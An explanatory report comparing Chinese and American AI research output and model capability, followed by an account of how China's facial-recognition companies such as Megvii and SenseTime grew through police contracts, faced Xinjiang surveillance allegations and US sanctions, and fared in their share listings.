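The top 1 per cent of papers is the hardest to check. In September 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave volunteers about three months to predict how many such papers China would have that year for each American one. They saw roughly a one-in-four chance that China would reach parity. The result was 92 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones, counted before the year had ended. The organisers dropped the question for later years because the dataset was no longer available.

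China probably passed the United States in the top 1 per cent of AI papers by 2025, given how close it already was in 2021, but the evidence is indirect. For 2025, Hung puts China's share of high-impact AI papers at about 48 per cent and the American share at 13 to 14 per cent. A lead that large would suggest that the forecast for the top 1 per cent underestimated China, but Hung's 2025 data are provisional. They also show Chinese papers averaging about 38 citations each by 2025, which is hard to believe because papers that new have had little time to be cited.

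### Different measures, different winners

In 2020, which country led already depended on the type of publication counted. *AI Report* (2021), a summary of that year's AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that China had passed the United States in its share of citations to AI journal papers. The United States still published more conference papers, and its conference papers received more citations. This matters because AI researchers often present their best work at conferences.

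That American advantage has since shrunk. CSET found that between 2010 and 2019 China's share of papers at 13 top conferences grew from 13 to 31 per cent, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 per cent. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, examined more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. More of them worked in China than in the United States, whereas in 2022 27 per cent worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States.

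The table sets this result beside Hung's and those of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers (Hung) | 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% |
| Share of AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| NeurIPS authors, by place of work (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 | 41% | 34% |
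| Papers among the year's 100 most cited (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The figures in the first two rows are closer than they look. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39 per cent of papers but still counted those papers in the total. Without them, China's share would be about 29 per cent and the American share about 12 per cent.

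The American lead in the 100 most-cited papers is shrinking quickly. In 2021 it was 64 papers to 33. The lead also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China, as Cady and Etzioni did. The AI Index lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the 100 papers for 2024. If at least six of those 15 had no author from the mainland, China would be ahead by Cady and Etzioni's rule.

Even two studies of the same subject and years can reach different results. CSET compared its count of highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022 with one from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). CSET found the United States ahead in both machine learning and language processing, while ASPI found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. The studies used different databases and different methods of finding relevant papers. CSET also gave each country full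 credit for a joint paper, whereas ASPI split the credit among the authors.

The totals also don't show differences in subject. CSET found that China's highly cited work focused more on computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses. American work focused more on new methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots), and on ethics and safety. One country could lead in the totals and still depend on the other for its methods.

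### Joint papers

In 2021, 28 per cent of highly cited American papers and about 17 per cent of highly cited Chinese ones were US–Chinese collaborations, according to CSET's update. Because these are the same papers, the percentages imply that China had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States. Without the joint papers, the ratio would have been about 1.9 to 1. Much of China's growth came from papers with no foreign partner.

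Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that 29.9 per cent of AI papers involved institutions in more than one country. UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) summarises a 2025 report by the research company Digital Science that calls China the Western world's leading collaborator on AI.

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports that joint work also tends to attract more attention. CSET found a similar pattern across all sciences. Between 2010 and 2022, 33 per cent of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10 per cent of its other papers. Collaboration may not be the whole cause, because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily and a joint paper has ready readers in two countries.

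The count by country also doesn't show where researchers come from. Carnegie found that 57 per cent of the NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in China, including many who now work in the United States. But the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025.

### Papers and products

Papers are a poor guide to who has the best AI systems, because the companies that build those systems publish less of what they know. Industry made more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, but it contributed only six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 17 in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models or the data used to train them. China's lead in papers may therefore be partly due to secrecy at American companies.

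China's AI products are months behind those of the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

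The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, 130 days behind at its release, while Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says it briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. By March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 per cent on Stanford's measure. These comparisons exclude models that laboratories have not released, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

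## How did China's facial-recognition companies grow, and what did US sanctions change?

China's facial-recognition companies grew mainly by selling security and city-management systems to Chinese authorities. The contracts brought in money, and many probably also gave the companies useful data. US sanctions made it harder for the companies to buy American technology and raise money abroad, but Chinese customers kept buying from them. Of the four best-known companies, two later sold shares to the public and two withdrew their applications to do so.

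Nine days before WIRED published Simonite's "Behind the Rise of China's Facial-Recognition Giants" in September 2019, Megvii filed a prospectus in Hong Kong, disclosing its business, finances and risks ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public.

### Four companies and one technology

Megvii started in Beijing in 2011 and is best known for its Face++ software. Yitu followed in Shanghai in 2012, SenseTime in Hong Kong in 2014 and CloudWalk in Guangzhou in 2015. By 2019 all four had supplied Chinese police departments, as Zhao reported in *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO* (2019).

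Software of this kind usually recognises a face in four steps:

1. It finds the face in a photograph or video frame.
2. It rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. A deep-learning network turns the image into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network until two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not.
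4. It compares the template with stored ones and reports a match if the similarity passes a set threshold.

A common measure of similarity between templates a and b is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and lower when they differ.

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison with its owner's stored template. Identifying a stranger in a crowd is much harder, because the software must compare each face with everyone in a database. If it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 30 million faces would return about 30 wrong people. Requiring a closer match would remove some of them, but the software would also miss more correct matches.

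### Megvii's 2019 prospectus

Megvii's revenue rose from 68 million RMB in 2016 to 1.43 billion in 2018, according to Zhou's *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2019). In the first half of 2019 it was 949 million, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Most of this came from Megvii's "city IoT solutions" business, which combines software and sensors for public safety and traffic management. Its sales grew by 270 per cent to 694.8 million RMB in that half-year, and it served 112 Chinese cities, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. The business accounted for 73 per cent of Megvii's revenue and nearly four-fifths of the company's growth over the year. In 2016 it had brought in only about 27 per cent of revenue, according to AVCJ's *AI risk watching the watchers*.

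The 73 per cent includes traffic systems and customers outside government as well as police work. Megvii also ran an identity-checking business that handled about 2.4 million face checks a day for more than 1,100 corporate customers, according to the South China Morning Post. TechNode (2019) lists the payments company Ant Financial and the manufacturers Foxconn and Xiaomi among Megvii's clients.

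Megvii lost 5.2 billion RMB in the first half of 2019, more than five times its revenue. Much of this was a paper loss. Its investors held preferred shares that they could convert or redeem, and accounting rules treated these as debt. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the debt, and Megvii had to record the increase as a loss. After adjusting for this and some other costs, it reported a profit for the half-year.

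Megvii disclosed risks including misuse of AI by itself or others, bad publicity and "more drastic measures" by the United States, according to Quartz's *Chinese AI startup Megvii files for Hong Kong listing amid protests*. The company had set up an ethics committee with outside members and required customers to promise not to use its technology to infringe human rights. Elegant (2019), in *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong*, also describes whistle-blower procedures. Such a promise from a police force means little unless the supplier can see how officers use the software and is willing to stop supplying it.

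### Money and data from the state

The police paid these companies for software and could also provide video of the same faces from many angles, which a recognition network needs for training. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

A government contract can bring a firm both data and money, so their effects are difficult to separate. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) separated them by comparing contracts that probably came with different amounts of data. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They classified each firm's first contract with a public security agency as data-rich if the area had an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance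 cameras per resident, and as data-scarce otherwise. Of these first contracts, 387 were data-rich and 532 were data-scarce.

The calculation is a subtraction:

effect of data = change in output after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

Firms in both groups gained a paying government customer, so the subtraction should remove most of that benefit. Output here means the number of software products a firm had registered with the Chinese government.

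After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, an increase of 20 per cent on their earlier output. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9. They had also released 2.9 more products for government customers. The researchers had thought that police work might draw engineers away from commercial software. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang says the opposite happened because a company can use the same algorithm for both kinds of customer.

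Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which could also explain their faster growth. But the result held after the researchers allowed for age, funding and earlier output, and the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The researchers also considered and rejected other explanations, such as better connections with local officials.

The study has some weaknesses. Beraja and colleagues did not observe what data each firm received, so they used cameras as a stand-in. Their software for sorting products by customer was right only 72 per cent of the time. They counted products, which can differ enormously in value. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. Some of that growth would probably have happened without a contract, but the result suggests that data added to an expansion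 that had other causes. It is much easier to document the money Megvii received than the data.

### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The most damaging accusation against these companies is that they helped the police monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's western Xinjiang region. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* describes a campaign of mass detention there from late 2016, with credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps.

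Human Rights Watch obtained a police app from Xinjiang and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse-engineer it. The app connects officers to a central system that collects data on residents and flags supposedly suspicious behaviour, such as using more electricity than normal or carrying a phone registered to someone else. At some checkpoints the system picks people out by their identity cards or phones as well as by their faces, and officers may then question or arrest them.

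When Human Rights Watch published these findings in May 2019, it wrote that the app used Megvii's Face++ to check faces against photographs. Megvii had already denied any relationship with the system. Later that month, it also said its access logs showed that the Face++ account in the app had never been active. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code in the log-in function did not work. It published a correction and removed Face++ from its recommendations, but stood by the rest of the report. Marinova (2019) noted in *Hong Kong’s Political Unrest Isn’t Stopping A.I. Startup Megvii* that Megvii's prospectus still listed damage to its reputation from the claim.

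ID Tech Wire's *Megvii Files to List on China's Star Market Exchange* later described Human Rights Watch as having cleared Megvii of wrongdoing in the case. That overstates the correction, which covers one version of one app, built by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. It doesn't settle what else Megvii sold or to whom.

In April 2019 The New York Times quoted marketing material in which CloudWalk offered to alert police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported on a Huawei document about a 2018 test, in which a camera system with Megvii's software could send a "Uighur alarm" to the police. Huawei replied that this was only a test, and Megvii said its systems were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. The documents are good evidence that companies advertised or tested ethnic recognition,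 but they do not show how often police used it.

### Sales abroad

Exports contributed little to Megvii's early growth. In the first half of 2019, 4.9 per cent of its revenue, about 46 million RMB, came from outside mainland China, according to BloombergQuint's *Alibaba-Backed Startup Tests Investors’ Appetite for AI Security in Hong Kong*. CloudWalk had a more prominent foreign project, a 2018 agreement to supply facial recognition to the government of Zimbabwe.

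In September 2019, the Carnegie Endowment counted 52 governments using "smart policing" systems, which analyse data to guide police work, and 64 using facial recognition. Both figures include systems from American and other suppliers as well as Chinese ones. Carnegie separately linked Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE, to AI surveillance in 63 countries. It did not count cameras or sales, or separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

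### The Entity List and the investment bans

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) lists 28 organisations: 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college, and eight companies. The department added CloudWalk in 2020.

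US officials cited human rights as the reason for the sanctions. They had concluded that the 28 organisations were implicated in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. In the notice, they accused the police bodies of taking part and the companies of enabling them. The notice contains no evidence about any particular company, so readers cannot use it to judge how strong the case against Megvii was.

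A supplier now needed a licence to send these companies any product covered by US export rules, which officials would normally refuse. The listing did not stop Americans from buying the companies' products or investing in the companies, but it made partners cautious. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019).

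In December 2021, the US Treasury added SenseTime to a list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. It added Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk six days later. The Treasury accused SenseTime of developing software that could identify Uyghurs by their ethnicity, an accusation SenseTime called unfounded. The ban threatened SenseTime directly because the company was about to sell shares. It had less immediate effect on Megvii and Yitu, whose shares did not trade on any exchange.

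### Five attempts to sell shares

Megvii had hoped to raise up to US$1 billion in Hong Kong. In November 2019, after the Entity List decision, the exchange sent it more questions, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019). The application lapsed in February 2020. Megvii then turned to Shanghai. It expected investors there to be more receptive, according to Tudor-Ackroyd's *China's Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai's Star Market* (2021).

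The Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved Megvii's application in September 2021, but the company never listed there and withdrew the application in November 2024. By July 2026 its old headquarters in Beijing was almost deserted and its three founders had gone separate ways, according to TMTPost's *旷视科技就这么没了*. One of them, Tang Wenbin, was expanding a new company, Dexmal, less than a kilometre away. The article is a somewhat dramatic commentary, and the state of the old headquarters does not prove that Megvii has closed.

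SenseTime filed its own draft prospectus in Hong Kong in 2021. It postponed the share sale when the Treasury imposed its ban, then raised about US$740 million later that month, much of it from Chinese state-backed investors. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion RMB in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, then recovered to 3.8 billion in 2024. By then generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material, brought in more than 60 per cent of sales. SenseTime remains listed in Hong Kong and is now partly state-owned.

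CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in May 2022 and introduced a language model the following year. Yitu, which had moved into medical software and AI chips, applied to list there in 2020 but withdrew its application in 2021. It remains private.

### Sanctions, competition and weak demand

All four companies were on the Entity List, yet SenseTime could still sell shares in Hong Kong and CloudWalk in Shanghai. American sanctions alone therefore cannot explain why Megvii and Yitu failed in Shanghai. The list probably contributed to the failure of Megvii's Hong Kong application, as the exchange's questions suggest, but analysts already had doubts before the decision. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) cites Megvii's unclear relationship with China's security services, the turmoil in Hong Kong's market and the threat of a blacklisting.

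The best financial evidence comes from Megvii's *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), its Shanghai prospectus. The losses below exclude changes in the value of the preferred shares.

| Megvii | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million RMB) | 854 | 1,260 | 1,391 |
| Gross margin | 62% | 43% | 33% |
| Research and development (million RMB) | 606 | 1,035 | 999 |
| Loss (million RMB) | 532 | 1,262 | 1,405 |

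The 2018 revenue is 40 per cent lower than in the Hong Kong prospectus, so combining these figures with the earlier ones would not give a reliable growth rate.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. Megvii's fell by 20 percentage points in 2019, but the Entity List decision came only in October of that year, so sanctions can explain little of this first drop. Megvii wrote that its margin depended on its product mix, the cost of the materials and services it bought, and competition. It had many competitors, given the thousands of firms that Beraja and colleagues counted.

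Megvii's revenue grew by 47 per cent in 2019 but only 10 per cent in 2020. This slowdown fits the timing of the sanctions better, but it also coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic. In the first half of 2021 revenue was 91 per cent higher than a year earlier, mainly because of city and supply-chain systems. The sanctions were still in force, so they had evidently not driven away its Chinese customers.

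Megvii had trouble getting those customers to pay. They owed it 899 million RMB at the end of 2020, nearly a third of it from a single data-centre project in Liaocheng. Megvii was also spending 72 per cent of its revenue on research and development. It would have lost a lot of money even without American sanctions.

Megvii judged that the Entity List would not seriously harm its daily sales. It expected possible difficulty buying foreign chips and servers, and some harm to its research exchanges and expansion abroad. Megvii was trying to sell shares, so it had a reason to play down such problems, but the sales figures for 2021 support its judgment about sales. The harm from worse chips and lost research partners is harder to see in the accounts, and it may have grown once the companies turned to generative AI, which needs far more computing power than facial recognition.
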